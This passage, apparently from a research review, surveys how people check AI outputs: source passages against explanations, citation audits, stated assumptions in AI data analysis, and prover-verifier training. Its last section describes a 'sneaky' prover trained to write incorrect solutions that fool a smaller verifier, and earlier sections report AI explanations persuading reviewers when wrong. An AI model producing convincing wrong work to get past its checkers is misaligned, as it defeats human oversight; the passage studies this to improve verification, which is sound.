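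Acceptance also differed more between groups when answers were synthesised. People with explanations accepted far more of these answers than anyone else, and people with passages accepted fewer than people with the full article. Irons and colleagues suggest that when checking was hard, people with explanations accepted the answer because that was easier, while people whose passages did not settle the matter preferred to reject it. Both suggestions are speculative and the researchers call these analyses exploratory, but the results give designers a reason to show passages for simple facts and send reviewers to the full document for summaries.

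### Explanations that defend the answer

The experiment's most important limit is how the researchers produced the explanations. They prompted the AI model to "justify why this answer is appropriate", even when the answer was wrong. The model sometimes explained why the answer was wrong instead, and the researchers kept those explanations. But participants had read that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct, so they had good reason to treat a one-sided defence as an independent check. The experiment is strong evidence against showing reviewers such defences, but an explanation from an AI that had tried to check the answer might have helped them more.

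The participants were paid members of the US public with no stake in the quality of the data. Professionals who know the subject might be harder to persuade. But the researchers excluded articles for which a participant had barely opened the evidence or had finished in under 30 seconds, so real reviewers who skip the evidence would catch fewer errors than these participants did.

The planted errors may also differ from the mistakes that AI systems make, though an error rate of 30% is plausible. *Using a Human-AI Teaming Approach to Create and Curate Scientific Datasets* (Bölücü, Irons and colleagues, 2026) describes scientists in four fields using SCILIRE, CSIRO's own extraction tool. In their first batches, the scientists changed 7% to 35% of the values it extracted, though some changes may have concerned wording rather than facts.

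An earlier experiment found the same danger when the AI had not been told to slant its explanations. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 people to judge 20 claims each. Other people had written the claims from Wikipedia to fool readers, and half were false. Some participants saw only the claim. Others also saw ten Wikipedia passages, ChatGPT's explanation of whether the claim was true, or both. Another group saw a *contrastive explanation*, in which ChatGPT argued for and against the claim side by side. ChatGPT's ordinary explanations were right about 78% of the claims.

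| What people saw | Accuracy when the ordinary explanation was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Ten passages | 79% | 54% |
| An explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Arguments for and against | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and an explanation | 87% | 43% |

Again, overall accuracy was almost the same with explanations (74%) as with passages (73%), but people took about one minute per claim with explanations and two and a half with passages. When the explanation was wrong, people did worse than with no help. Many wrote that it looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages, even if the quotation or the reasoning was wrong. Those who did catch a wrong explanation most often noticed that it contradicted itself, as when one explanation gave details that supported a claim it labeled false.

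Contrastive explanations reduced this over-reliance, but they also lowered people's accuracy from 87% to 73% on claims where the AI's verdict was right, because people could no longer simply adopt that verdict. The AI can also invent a good argument for the wrong side. One false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in all-time wins. ChatGPT correctly ranked him fifth when arguing against the claim, but when arguing for it, ChatGPT repeated that he was third and cited Wikipedia as evidence. A reader who saw only the two arguments would have to look up Torre's rank to know which was right.

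Showing people an explanation with the passages was not significantly better than showing the passages alone. The explanation seemed to help when it was right and hurt when it was wrong, and it saved no time. The experiment had only 16 people per group, so it could have missed a moderate difference in either direction. It also used GPT-3.5, which is long out of date. A newer model would be wrong less often, but people might not be better at noticing its errors.

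Irons and colleagues relate their result to older research on automation, which found that automating the search for information tends to help people, while automating the decision makes them less able to catch errors because they stop engaging with the task. This fits Fok and Weld's argument that an explanation helps only if it lets a person verify the answer. Readers can use a source passage to make a judgement, but may skip making one when given an explanation with a verdict. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) also reports that sources reduced people's reliance on wrong answers and increased their reliance on right ones. It adds that irrelevant sources or broken links would presumably not help.

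### Linking each claim to its source

The simplest kind of source is a citation to a whole document, which leaves the reviewer to find the relevant part. People in the CSIRO experiment could find it in under a minute because the documents were news articles, but finding it in a long technical report would take much longer.

A source passage saves the reviewer from searching the document for the extracted fact. The reviewer only has to confirm that the words match if the answer quotes the passage, but has to judge whether the meaning is the same if the answer rewords it. *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (2024) treats quotation and free rewording as two ends of a scale, and measures how long a person takes to decide whether a sentence's citations cover it. It also distinguishes the citations' precision from their coverage, because part of a sentence can lack support even when every citation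 is accurate.

SCILIRE shows the three best-matching paragraphs with the shared words in bold, and offers explanations on request. It also displays a score for how closely an entry's wording matches the document. This score is useful for finding invented text, but it doesn't measure whether an entry is correct. An entry of "15 mg" would closely match "1.5 mg" in the document, while a correct paraphrase could score poorly.

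*Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References* (Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues, 2023) introduces a more exact kind of link for text based on tables. Its system, SymGen, prompts an AI model to summarise a table, such as the statistics of a basketball game. Wherever the summary needs a name or number from the table, the model writes the name of the cell, such as "visitor.city", and an ordinary program replaces it with the cell's contents, such as "Portland". The model can't miscopy a number, because it never writes the number itself. A reader who moves the cursor over "Portland" sees which cell it came from. The model can also write a calculation, such as adding the points from the first two quarters to get the half-time score, and the result stays linked to both original numbers.

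Adding such links afterwards by searching the table for matching values works badly, because the same number can appear in many cells. In a test on 20 games, fewer than half of the links added this way pointed to the right cell, compared with more than 99% of SymGen's.

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues then asked 60 people to check four summaries each, two with links and two without. To create errors, they had replaced one number with a slightly different one from another cell. People took 20% less time with the links, a smaller saving than such exact links might suggest, and were no more likely to find an error. They also felt 5% more confident and found the task 14% easier.

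One reason may be that an exact link can lead to the wrong cell. If a summary gives a player's rebounds as points, the number matches the table exactly, and the reader has to notice the cell's label to catch the error. MIT's *Making it easier to verify an AI model's responses* (2024) acknowledges that a person checking the text may miss this. The words around a linked number can also be wrong. In "scored a season-high 30 points", the link might confirm the 30, but a table for a single game can't confirm that it was a season high. SymGen at least leaves such words unhighlighted, so the reader can see which parts need more attention. According to MIT, the system worked only with tables in 2024, but the researchers hoped to extend it to other text and to test it with doctors on clinical summaries.

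### Audits of AI citations

These links help only if the source supports the claim, and a working link shows only that the source exists. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, which concerns health information, distinguishes three questions about a citation: whether the source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for the reader's purpose.

SourceCheckup is an automated audit that checks whether the sources cited in medical answers support the statements made. Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* describes an early version, which tested five models on 1,200 questions. Four of the models invented many of the web addresses they cited. A version of GPT-4 that searched the web first did not, but up to 30% of its statements were unsupported by any of the sources it gave, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one such statement.

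In *DeepTRACE*, Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) audited nine AI search and research tools on 303 questions. They split each answer into statements and built two grids, with a row for each statement and a column for each source. One grid marks which sources each statement cites, and the other marks which sources support it. Citation accuracy is the share of citations marked in the first grid that are also marked in the second. In their worked example, the cited source supports the statement for four of the answer's seven citations, so citation accuracy is 4/7, or 57%.

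The grids also show which statements have no support in any listed source, a more serious fault than citing the wrong source from the list. In August 2025, GPT-5's deep research mode, which searches at length and writes a long report, had a citation accuracy of 79%, and 12.5% of its relevant statements had no support. For GPT-5's ordinary web search, the figures were 31% and 59%, so most of its citations led to pages that did not support the statement.

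More recent audits have found similar problems. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on research questions. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right topic. The share of cited claims supported by the linked page ranged from 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5. A reviewer who only checks that a link opens a relevant page therefore learns little about whether the claim is right.

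The share of supported claims also fell when Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls, such as searches, from two to 150. It dropped from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. They attribute the drop to information overload, but their method may account for part of it. The method judges each source separately, so a sentence that combines facts from two sources can fail on both. It also applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it. Longer searches may well produce more sentences that combine sources, and the method would count many of those as failures.

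An audit's result can depend heavily on whether it accepts partial support. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) checked 4,649 citations from three models' answers to biomedical research questions, all of them to real papers or trials. The source fully supported the claim in 37% of cases, partly supported it in 47%, and did not support it in 16%. The models would therefore score 37% if an audit required full support and 84% if it also accepted partial support.

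Partial support often means that the claim leaves out a detail from the source. If a trial found that a drug worked in adults over 65, it only partly supports the claim that the drug works in adults. *CompareDR* (2026) tells its AI judge to preserve every condition, date and denominator in a claim, and to count a source that supports only one component as partial support. It also allows several sources to support a claim jointly. These rules are sensible for human reviewers too.

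The audits rely on AI judges, which make mistakes. Venkit and colleagues compared their judge with people on 100 decisions about support and found only moderate agreement (a correlation of 0.62). In *OpenBioRQ*, a second AI judge rated 11% of sources as unsupportive, compared with 16% for the first. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, and newer models may do better. But audits with different questions, models and judges have all found many real, relevant sources that don't support the claims citing them. This matters because people find an answer more credible when it has more citations, whether or not those citations support it, according to earlier studies cited in *Verified Misguidance* (2026).

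### What a passage cannot show

A passage can support a claim and still leave out something that would change the reviewer's mind. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, the ten passages contained all the evidence needed to judge a claim only 81.5% of the time. When some evidence was missing, people were less accurate, and the accuracy of ChatGPT's explanations fell from 80% to 68%. One false claim was that the Bee Gees had toured eleven times. A participant found a couple of tours in the passages, which didn't show how many there were in total, and guessed that the claim was true.

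The same difficulty arises when an AI's answer is incomplete. The right answer on threats to the capercaillie included predators and changes in spring weather due to climate change. Suppose an AI had listed only predators. Every passage about predators would support the answer, and the reviewer would see no sign that a threat was missing. The CSIRO search method would make this worse because it used the words of the AI's answer to choose paragraphs, so it would favour those about predators. Searching with the question alone would be more likely to find the paragraph about the weather. To be sure that a list or summary is complete, though, a reviewer has to read the whole article. Irons and colleagues cite a study by Butcher and colleagues in which people worked faster from excerpts than from full texts but were more likely to miss key information.

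Omissions can also make an answer one-sided. Venkit and colleagues included 168 questions on debated topics, such as why alternative energy can't replace fossil fuels. They counted an answer as one-sided unless it gave points both for and against the position in the question. The deep research tools gave one-sided answers to between 55% and 95% of these questions. A reviewer could check every citation in such an answer, find them all accurate, and not notice what was left out.

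The source may also be wrong or unsuitable. *Verified Misguidance* points out that most audits test only whether a source supports the answer, not whether it is appropriate for the question. A company's advertisement, for example, may fully support a claim about its own product and still be a poor source for it. *CompareDR* therefore has its judge give two verdicts, one on whether the cited source supports the claim and another on whether all the available evidence does. The people in the CSIRO experiment checked only the first, because an answer counted as correct if it matched the article.

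## Stated assumptions: checking an AI-assisted data analysis

A data analysis can match its source data exactly, contain no calculation errors, and still reach the wrong conclusion, because it also depends on choices that the data don't settle, such as which records to leave out and what to compare. AI systems often make these choices without mentioning them. If an AI system states them as assumptions, a reviewer can concentrate on the few that affect the conclusion instead of repeating the analysis.

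### One football dataset, 29 analyses

In *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (2018), Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues gave 29 teams of analysts the same data and asked whether football referees are more likely to give red cards to players with dark skin than to those with light skin. The data covered 2,053 players from the top men's leagues of England, France, Germany and Spain, and the referees they had encountered during their careers. Two people had rated the players' skin tone from photographs, when available.

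Twenty teams found a statistically significant tendency for darker-skinned players to receive more red cards, and nine did not. The median estimate of the effect was an odds ratio of 1.31, where 1 means no difference. Because red cards are rare, this means players with the darkest skin were about 31% more likely to receive one than players with the lightest. The lowest estimate was 0.89, or about 11% less likely, and the highest was 2.93, or nearly three times as likely.

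Between them, the teams adjusted for 21 different combinations of other factors, such as a player's position. This choice can change the result, as an invented example shows. Suppose defenders get six red cards per 1,000 matches and forwards get three, whatever their skin tone. If 60% of darker-skinned players and 40% of lighter-skinned players are defenders, and the rest are forwards, the two groups average 4.8 and 4.2 red cards per 1,000 matches. An analyst who compares these averages finds a difference of 14%, while one who compares players in the same position finds none. Both calculations are correct, but a report would be wrong to use the first as evidence of biased refereeing.

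Some assumptions are hard to spot even in well-documented code. The dataset gave each player's club at the time of data collection, but many of the red cards dated from earlier seasons. An analyst who adjusts for club therefore assumes that players who changed clubs don't distort the result.

The teams also reviewed one another's methods, but the quality ratings did not account for the differences in results. The analysts' expertise and prior beliefs did not readily explain them either. A reviewer who looked only for incompetent or biased analysts would probably not have found out why the results differed.

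### The same exercise with AI analysts

Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, repeated the exercise with AI agents, using the football data, a trial of AI assistance for programmers, and American election surveys. They specified the exact quantity to estimate, because analysts can otherwise disagree by answering different versions of a question. An AI auditor read the full record of each analysis and rejected those with invented results or serious faults in method. Of 4,946 analyses, 3,303 passed, but these still disagreed about whether the data supported the hypothesis and, for the election surveys, about the direction of the effect.

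The researchers also varied the agents' instructions. Telling an agent that the hypothesis was plausible or implausible made a modest difference, but telling it to search for supporting evidence made a large one. The share of analyses that supported the hypothesis differed by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the dataset, between the most sceptical instructions and those that most insistently demanded support. The auditor rejected 57% of the analyses produced under the most insistent instructions, compared with 21% to 23% under the ordinary, sceptical and enthusiastic ones. These rejections reduced the effect of the instructions but did not remove it. Bertran and colleagues therefore recommend publishing the exact prompts with the analysis.

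Other studies differ on how much the beliefs given to an agent affect its conclusions. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), agents with opposing prior beliefs often reached opposing conclusions from the same data in political science, public health, psychology and biology. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) ran the coding agents Claude Code and Codex 20 times each on data about immigration and social policy. Giving them an anti-immigration belief changed their methods but did not shift their overall estimates or final verdicts. The studies used different prompts and questions, which may explain the different results.

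*Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* also separates the choice of method from the rule that turns estimates into a verdict. The agents' estimates were broadly in line with those of human analysts, and the weakness was in their verdicts. A reviewer should therefore check the verdict rule as well as the method. For example, two analysts who both require statistical significance can reach opposite verdicts from the same estimate if one calculates a wider margin of error.

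*Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) found that identical prompts and settings could produce different results, and it recommends running an analysis many times, with models from at least two providers. It tested only one task on one dataset and did not let the models revise their code, so it can't show how often results vary with current agents.

### Finding the load-bearing assumptions

Listing every choice in an analysis would give the reviewer too much to check. The useful ones to list are the *load-bearing assumptions*, which could plausibly be wrong by enough to change the conclusion. The term comes from *assumption-based planning*, a method the research organisation RAND developed mainly for the US Army. According to RAND's *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002), unwelcome surprises often happen when an assumption fails that an organisation's leaders did not expect to fail or had forgotten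 they were making.

The method, as Dewar sets it out in that book, has five steps:

1. Identify the assumptions behind the plan.
2. Find those that are both load-bearing and vulnerable.
3. Choose *signposts*, which are signs that a vulnerable assumption may be failing.
4. Take *shaping actions* to help keep the assumption true.
5. Take *hedging actions* to prepare for its failure.

The second step combines two tests. An assumption is load-bearing, in Dewar's sense, if the plan depends on it, and vulnerable if plausible events could make it fail. The Lateral Lens's *Assumption-Based Planning*, a guide to the method, traces the first test to earlier work by Dewar and colleagues, who called an assumption "important" if its negation would significantly change the plan. An assumption is worth a reviewer's limited time only if it passes both tests, which is why the definition above includes the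 plausible range.

### A worked example

Suppose an AI system drafts a report that recommends buying software for 9,000 a month. It estimates that each of 200 employees will save 1.5 hours a month, and values an hour at 40. The monthly benefit is 200 × 1.5 × 40 = 12,000, so the company would appear to gain 3,000 a month.

The three factors are multiplied together, so a fall of 25% in any one of them reduces the benefit to 9,000 and removes the gain. The calculation alone therefore gives no reason to check one factor before another. The reviewer also needs to know how far each could plausibly fall:

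| Factor | Estimate | Break-even value | Plausible range | Could it remove the gain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 200 | 150 | 195 to 205 | No |
| Value of an hour | 40 | 30 | 38 to 42 | No |
| Hours saved per employee | 1.5 | 1.125 | 0.5 to 2 | Yes |

The company knows its headcount and wages closely, so only the hours saved could be low enough for the software to lose money. At half an hour, the software would lose 5,000 a month, and at two hours it would gain 7,000. If every value in that range were equally likely, the chance of a loss would be about 42%.

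The reviewer can therefore concentrate on one number. The report should give the break-even value beside the recommendation: "The software pays for itself if employees save at least 1.125 hours a month each. This report assumes 1.5, but the true figure could be between 0.5 and 2." It should also give the source of the 1.5 figure. A supplier's brochure would be poor evidence, and so would employees' impressions, since people can badly misjudge how much time AI saves them.

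The break-even value also shows how precise the check has to be. If a trial with some of the employees finds a saving of 1.3 hours, give or take 0.1, the whole range is above 1.125 and the recommendation stands. If the margin is 0.3, the range includes values below break-even and the company needs a longer trial.

Changing one factor at a time can miss the combined effect of several small errors. If all three estimates were about 9% too high, the gain would almost disappear, even though no single factor had fallen by 25%. Here the risk is small because headcount and wages vary little. With both at the bottom of their ranges, the break-even value rises only from 1.125 to about 1.21 hours. When several factors are uncertain, the report should include a test that changes them together.

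The remaining steps of assumption-based planning apply after the decision. A measured saving below 1.125 hours would be a signpost, training employees to use the software would be a shaping action, and a contract the company can cancel each month would be a hedge.

Most statistical analyses have no single formula for a break-even value, but an analyst can rerun the analysis with each reasonable choice and see which choices reverse the conclusion. Researchers call this a *multiverse analysis*. People used to have to list the alternatives by hand, but AI agents can now produce many of them easily.

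Bertran and colleagues also used agents to test whether a written method leaves out anything important. They gave the agents one team's documented method from the football study and had them fill in the gaps, allowing departures the agents thought were justified. The estimates clustered around the team's own, and the undocumented choices did not change the conclusion, so a reader of that team's report could worry less about the missing details. If the estimates had varied widely, a reviewer could have looked for the choices responsible.

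### Do stated assumptions help people catch errors?

*Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition* (Kazemitabaar, Grossman and colleagues, 2024) describes a study in which 15 people who regularly analysed data tried an assistant based on ChatGPT. Of their 301 prompts, 36 corrected an assumption the AI had made. The researchers then built two assistants that let people edit the assumptions directly. Stepwise showed the assumptions and code for one step at a time. Phasewise showed all the assumptions together, arranged by column of the dataset, followed by a plan and then the code.

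The researchers compared these two assistants with a chat assistant in an experiment with 18 people who were proficient in Python. Each person did six tasks, two with each assistant. In one task, the user asked for the five highest-rated products by Nivea, and the AI overlooked Nivea's sub-brands and failed to clean up the ratings column. Every task had two such problems, and the researchers had confirmed in advance that all three assistants failed every time without help. The participants knew that their job was to find and correct the AI's mistakes.

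They said they had finished while errors remained in 31 of the 108 tasks. The researchers then gave them a hint.

| | Chat | Phasewise | Stepwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks attempted | 36 | 36 | 36 |
| Hints needed because errors remained | 13 | 10 | 8 |
| Tasks never completed correctly | 1 | 2 | 4 |

The differences in the number of hints were not statistically significant, and the results are consistent with either a real benefit from Stepwise or none. If the tasks are independent, a study would need roughly 160 tasks with each assistant to have a good chance of detecting a difference as large as the one between 13 and 8. Completion times did not differ significantly either, and they were imprecise because participants thought aloud as they worked.

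The participants' opinions differed much more clearly. They felt significantly more in control with both new assistants, and found it easier to verify the results and fix mistakes. One participant said that editable assumptions encouraged a more critical attitude, while the chat assistant's fixed ones made it tempting to "just go with it". These are good reasons to prefer the new designs, but they don't show that people caught more errors. Kazemitabaar and colleagues describe the greater control as a perception and call for measurements of actual control.

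The experiment also can't show whether stating assumptions is better than hiding them, because the chat assistant listed its assumptions too. The main difference was that people could edit the assumptions only in the new assistants. The new assistants had other features too, such as a side panel for asking questions about the data, which participants used 82 times, mostly to understand the data and its limitations.

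One case suggests how a stated assumption can help. The task was to find popular Korean dramas with only one genre, and the AI failed to exclude those whose genre was "Unknown". Phasewise showed statistics for each column next to the assumptions about it. One participant saw "Unknown" in the statistics and immediately corrected the assumption. The assumption was easier to check because the evidence against it was on the same screen.

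Gu, Shang and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?*, observed checking in more detail. They gave each of 22 analysts at a large software company one to four AI-written analyses, along with the code, an explanation and the data at each stage. Most of the analyses contained real errors made by ChatGPT's data analysis tool. In one, the user wanted to know how many of the products bought in November had been returned, and the AI counted units instead of distinct products.

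The researchers recorded 52 attempts at checking, 39 of them on analyses with errors. In 41 attempts, people began by working out what the AI had done, and they often turned to the data after noticing a possible problem. Some of the most effective checks used knowledge from outside the analysis. In two derived checks of this kind, one person investigated a result because 2,800 flights in a day seemed too many, and another noticed that a list of Bollywood films included *Jurassic World*.

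Participants who relied on the AI's reasoning could miss an error. One used the AI's explanation and code to work out what the result should look like, saw that the actual result matched, and wrongly concluded that the analysis was correct. The comparison could not reveal the mistake because the expected result contained it too.

Gu and colleagues observed that people often noticed errors faster when the AI clearly stated its assumptions. In an analysis of hotel rankings, for example, the AI wrote that it was assuming a column labelled "2021" held each hotel's rank in that year. The assumption was wrong, and two participants spotted the error from the explanation. However, the AI stated its assumptions in only some of the tasks, and the tasks also differed in other ways. The researchers did not control for these differences or report an overall detection rate, so the benefit remains a promising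 hypothesis.

Both experiments used AI systems that are now old. The 2026 studies of AI analysts add much better evidence that hidden choices can change conclusions, even after an audit, but they don't measure whether a person who sees those choices catches more errors.

### Unread lists and missing assumptions

Reviewers may not read a long list of assumptions. Participants felt significantly more overwhelmed by information with Phasewise than with the chat assistant, and one complained that some of its assumptions were irrelevant to the task. Ranking the assumptions reduces this problem. In the software example, the report needs one sentence about the hours saved, and the headcount and wage figures can go in an appendix. The ranking also needs checking, because if the AI wrongly gives the hours saved a range of 1.4 to 1.6, the assumption will look safe and the reviewer may skip it.

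The AI may also leave out the assumption that matters most. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) notes that when Bertran and colleagues recovered 1,120 decisions from their agents' analyses, about a third did not fit the fixed list of choices they had prepared. In one case, a decision missing from the list changed the conclusion. A standard checklist could therefore miss important choices even if the AI filled it in honestly.

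The software example has an omission of this kind. The calculation values every saved hour at 40, which assumes that employees spend all the saved time on useful work. If they use less than 75% of it that way, the software loses money even if each employee saves 1.5 hours. Nobody would find this assumption by varying the three numbers in the formula, because the formula does not include it.

There are two partial remedies. Several agents can analyse the data independently, ideally using different models, so that a reviewer can look for hidden choices where their results differ. This won't reveal an assumption they all share, and they might all count saved time as money. The reviewer should therefore also start from the decision and ask what would have to be true for it to be right. The company gains 3,000 a month only if it spends less or gets more work done, which depends on what employees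 do with the time they save. If the request has more than one reasonable meaning, the report should answer each one separately.

Intelligence analysts use a similar technique, the *key assumptions check*. They write down a judgement, list everything that must be true for it to hold, and ask why they believe each item and what could make it false. Intelligence agencies have taught the technique for years, but researchers have done little to test whether it makes judgements more accurate, so its popularity is weak evidence that listing assumptions works.

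In data analysis, unlike in much intelligence work, a reviewer can often recalculate the result to test whether an assumption matters. Recalculation is enough to show, for example, that the software stops paying for itself below 1.125 hours. It is still unknown whether reviewers who see that number make better decisions. An experiment could test this by giving people the same correct and faulty analyses with no list of assumptions, a full list, or a short ranked one, and leaving the decisive assumption out of some of the lists. It would then compare how many faulty analyses people rejected, how many sound ones they accepted, and how long they took.

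## Training models to write solutions that a weaker checker can verify

Certificates, source passages and stated assumptions accompany an answer to help a reviewer check it. Developers can also train a model to write solutions that are easier to check. This training requires a way to score how checkable a solution is, and asking people to judge every solution would be slow and expensive. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI used a small language model in place of the human reviewer. They aimed to improve *legibility*, which here means how accurately and quickly a reader can tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. They trained their models on grade-school word problems, then tested whether people also found the solutions easier to judge.

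### When only the answer counts

Language models usually write out their working before they give an answer. In *reinforcement learning*, a model tries many solutions, and training makes the ones that earn a reward more likely. If the reward depends only on the final answer, the model gets no reward for making its working readable.

Kirchner and colleagues trained a model from the GPT-4 family this way. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer, often solved the same problem in several ways, and eventually became largely unintelligible, even when the answer was right. People with 45 seconds per solution judged them more slowly than solutions from before the training. They also made nearly twice as many errors, according to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024). Their judgments worsened most on problems that the model could not reliably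 solve, which are the ones that most need checking.

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, prove that rewarding correct answers alone lets a model's working move arbitrarily far from human language. Training a model to imitate a fixed set of written solutions limits this drift. The proof shows only that drift can happen, so Sullivan and Koller also used each method to train three small models on grade-school mathematics. Other models tried to guess the answers from the first part of the working. For two of the trained models, which could solve at most 8% of the problems beforehand, guessing was harder after reward training than after imitation. For the third, which could already solve about 61%, there was almost no difference. Sullivan and Koller conclude that drift arises when a model has to discover new ways of reasoning. Three small models are thin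 evidence, but if the conclusion holds, the hardest problems tend to produce the least readable solutions.

### The prover-verifier game

The game uses a large model that writes solutions, called the *prover*, and a much smaller one that scores them, called the *verifier*. In the main experiment, the verifier's original training had taken about a thousandth as much computing as the prover's. Each round has three steps:

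1. The verifier studies solutions to problems with known answers, half of them wrong, and learns to score the correct ones higher.
2. The prover practises two roles, which a prompt assigns at random. In the "helpful" role, it earns rewards for correct solutions that the verifier scores highly. In the "sneaky" role, it earns them for incorrect solutions that the verifier scores highly.
3. The researchers add the prover's new solutions, including those that fooled the verifier, to the material for training the next verifier.

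Both models restart from their original state in every round, so only the verifier's training data changes between rounds. The researchers also split the problems in half so that the prover and the verifier never train on the same problem.

The sneaky role is necessary because a verifier could otherwise do well without reliably rejecting incorrect solutions. *Completeness* means accepting every correct solution, and *soundness* means rejecting every incorrect solution that a prover of the same kind could write. A verifier that accepted everything would be complete but not sound. A helpful prover's accidental mistakes may be easy to spot, so they are a poor test of soundness. The sneaky prover searches for mistakes the current verifier misses.

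Kirchner and colleagues analyse an idealised version of the game in which the verifier commits to a strategy first and the prover then makes its best response. They prove that the stable outcomes of this version are exactly those with both properties. The proof assumes that the prover can produce any solution, which no real model can do, and it doesn't guarantee that training will reach a stable outcome.

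The reward rule that worked best compares several solutions to the same problem. It subtracts the average verifier score from each solution's score. A solution at or below the average earns −1. Above the average, a solution earns the difference if it suits the prover's role and loses the same amount if it doesn't. For four solutions with invented scores, this gives:

| Solution | Score relative to average | Reward in the helpful role | Reward in the sneaky role |
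|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | +0.8 | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| Incorrect | +0.4 | −0.4 | 0.4 |
| Correct | −0.2 | −1 | −1 |
| Incorrect | −1.0 | −1 | −1 |

Oddly, the helpful prover gets a lower reward for a correct but unconvincing solution than for a fairly convincing wrong one. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a stricter rule, which gave a fixed penalty to every solution that didn't suit the prover's role and rewarded the rest with their verifier scores. Under that rule, the helpful and sneaky solutions developed different styles. The researchers suspect that the verifier could then tell them apart by style and learned little about the mathematics. Under the rule in the table, a very small model could tell helpful from sneaky solutions almost perfectly by the end of the first round, but did only about as well as guessing in the last.

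### Accuracy, robustness and the timed human study

Kirchner and colleagues tested the verifier from each round by training new provers solely to deceive it, and found that later verifiers took more training to fool. Verifiers a hundredth of the prover's size, from after the initial round, resisted every attack, though the attacks were limited to 8,000 training steps. Verifiers a thousandth of the prover's size remained vulnerable to two of the three attacks until round 4.

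The verifier's size also affected the solutions. When the verifier was a ten-thousandth of the prover's size, training became unstable and led to degenerate text. When it was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to read, possibly because a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a model like itself. Poorly chosen training settings could also explain both failures.

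The sneaky solutions also changed between rounds. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so the father is 45. A sneaky solution from round 1 multiplied 5 by 9 and got 36, an error a reader can catch by checking the arithmetic alone. One from round 3 multiplied Aliya's age by 5 instead of 3 and gave the father's age as 75. Its multiplications are all correct, so a reader has to compare the solution with the question to find the error.

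The helpful prover solved more problems as the rounds went on but never became as accurate as the model trained only for correctness. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the prover's accuracy at 60% and the other model's at 80%. OpenAI says the game kept half of the improvement from correctness-only training, which would put the starting model at about 40%.

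In the main human study, 75 paid contractors made 15,983 judgements of whether a solution was correct. They had 45 seconds for each, could not use a calculator or scratch paper, and never learned whether they had judged correctly. About half of the solutions were wrong. The researchers excluded four contractors who did no better than chance. Over the rounds of the game, the contractors became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions. By the end, the prover was solving many more problems than the starting model, and its solutions were as legible as that model's, but no more legible. Training for correctness alone would have made them less legible.

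The evidence about deceptive solutions is much weaker. It comes from an earlier pilot in which ten people had a minute per solution. Their accuracy on sneaky solutions was fairly high at first and fell over the rounds, as one would expect if the errors were getting subtler. But they saw the rounds in order over about a month, so tiredness could also explain the fall, and Kirchner and colleagues call the pilot potentially flawed. The main study can't show whether people became better at rejecting solutions designed to fool them, because it used only the helpful prover's accidental mistakes.

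### Separating the solver from the explainer

Kirchner and colleagues call the lost accuracy a *legibility tax*. Part of the loss may arise because the prover has to use the same text to find the answer and to convince the verifier. They suggest letting one model solve the problem in whatever way works best and having a second model rewrite the solution for readers.

Kim and Lee, at the Korean university KAIST, built such a system. They first train a *solver* for correctness alone, then leave it unchanged. A *translator* receives the problem and the solver's solution, and writes a new solution that should reach the same answer in a form the verifier can check. A *sneaky translator* writes convincing solutions with wrong answers. It receives the correct answer so that it can avoid it without having to solve the problem.

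The objective has three parts. The translation must be *faithful*, meaning that its answer matches the solver's. The verifier must accept the translation whenever that answer is correct, and must reject every solution with a wrong answer. Kim and Lee prove that the equilibria of their game are the cases that meet all three conditions. The solver can still be wrong, in which case the translator should pass on the wrong answer and the verifier should reject the translation.

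The solver and translator started from Llama 2, a model with 7 billion parameters, and the verifier from a 1.5-billion-parameter model. They trained on 16,000 grade-school problems, with two rounds of the game. The accuracy on 1,024 test problems was:

| System | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Original model | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

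The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so the tax almost vanished. But a translator can preserve accuracy just by copying the final answer. It matters more whether the translations are easier to check, which Kim and Lee did not test on people. They observed that the solutions became shorter and better structured, and that the sneaky translator took longer to fool the verifier in the second round. They also acknowledge that the ordinary game may have done badly partly because its prover could not reason before writing its proof.

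Their reward rule may also leave wrong answers too convincing. It compares four translations at a time and standardizes their verifier scores to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. When the solver is wrong, a faithful translation with an above-average score is penalized by the amount of that score, which should discourage convincing text. But a translation at or below average loses 2 points, and no score among four can exceed about 1.7, so the above-average translation always gets a higher reward. A stronger penalty for convincing translations of wrong answers might help reviewers more.

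The translator's text does not have to describe how the solver found the answer, so a sound translation could hide a flawed original solution. Similarly, someone formalizing a false argument in Lean can fix it without saying so, and the finished proof will not show the error.

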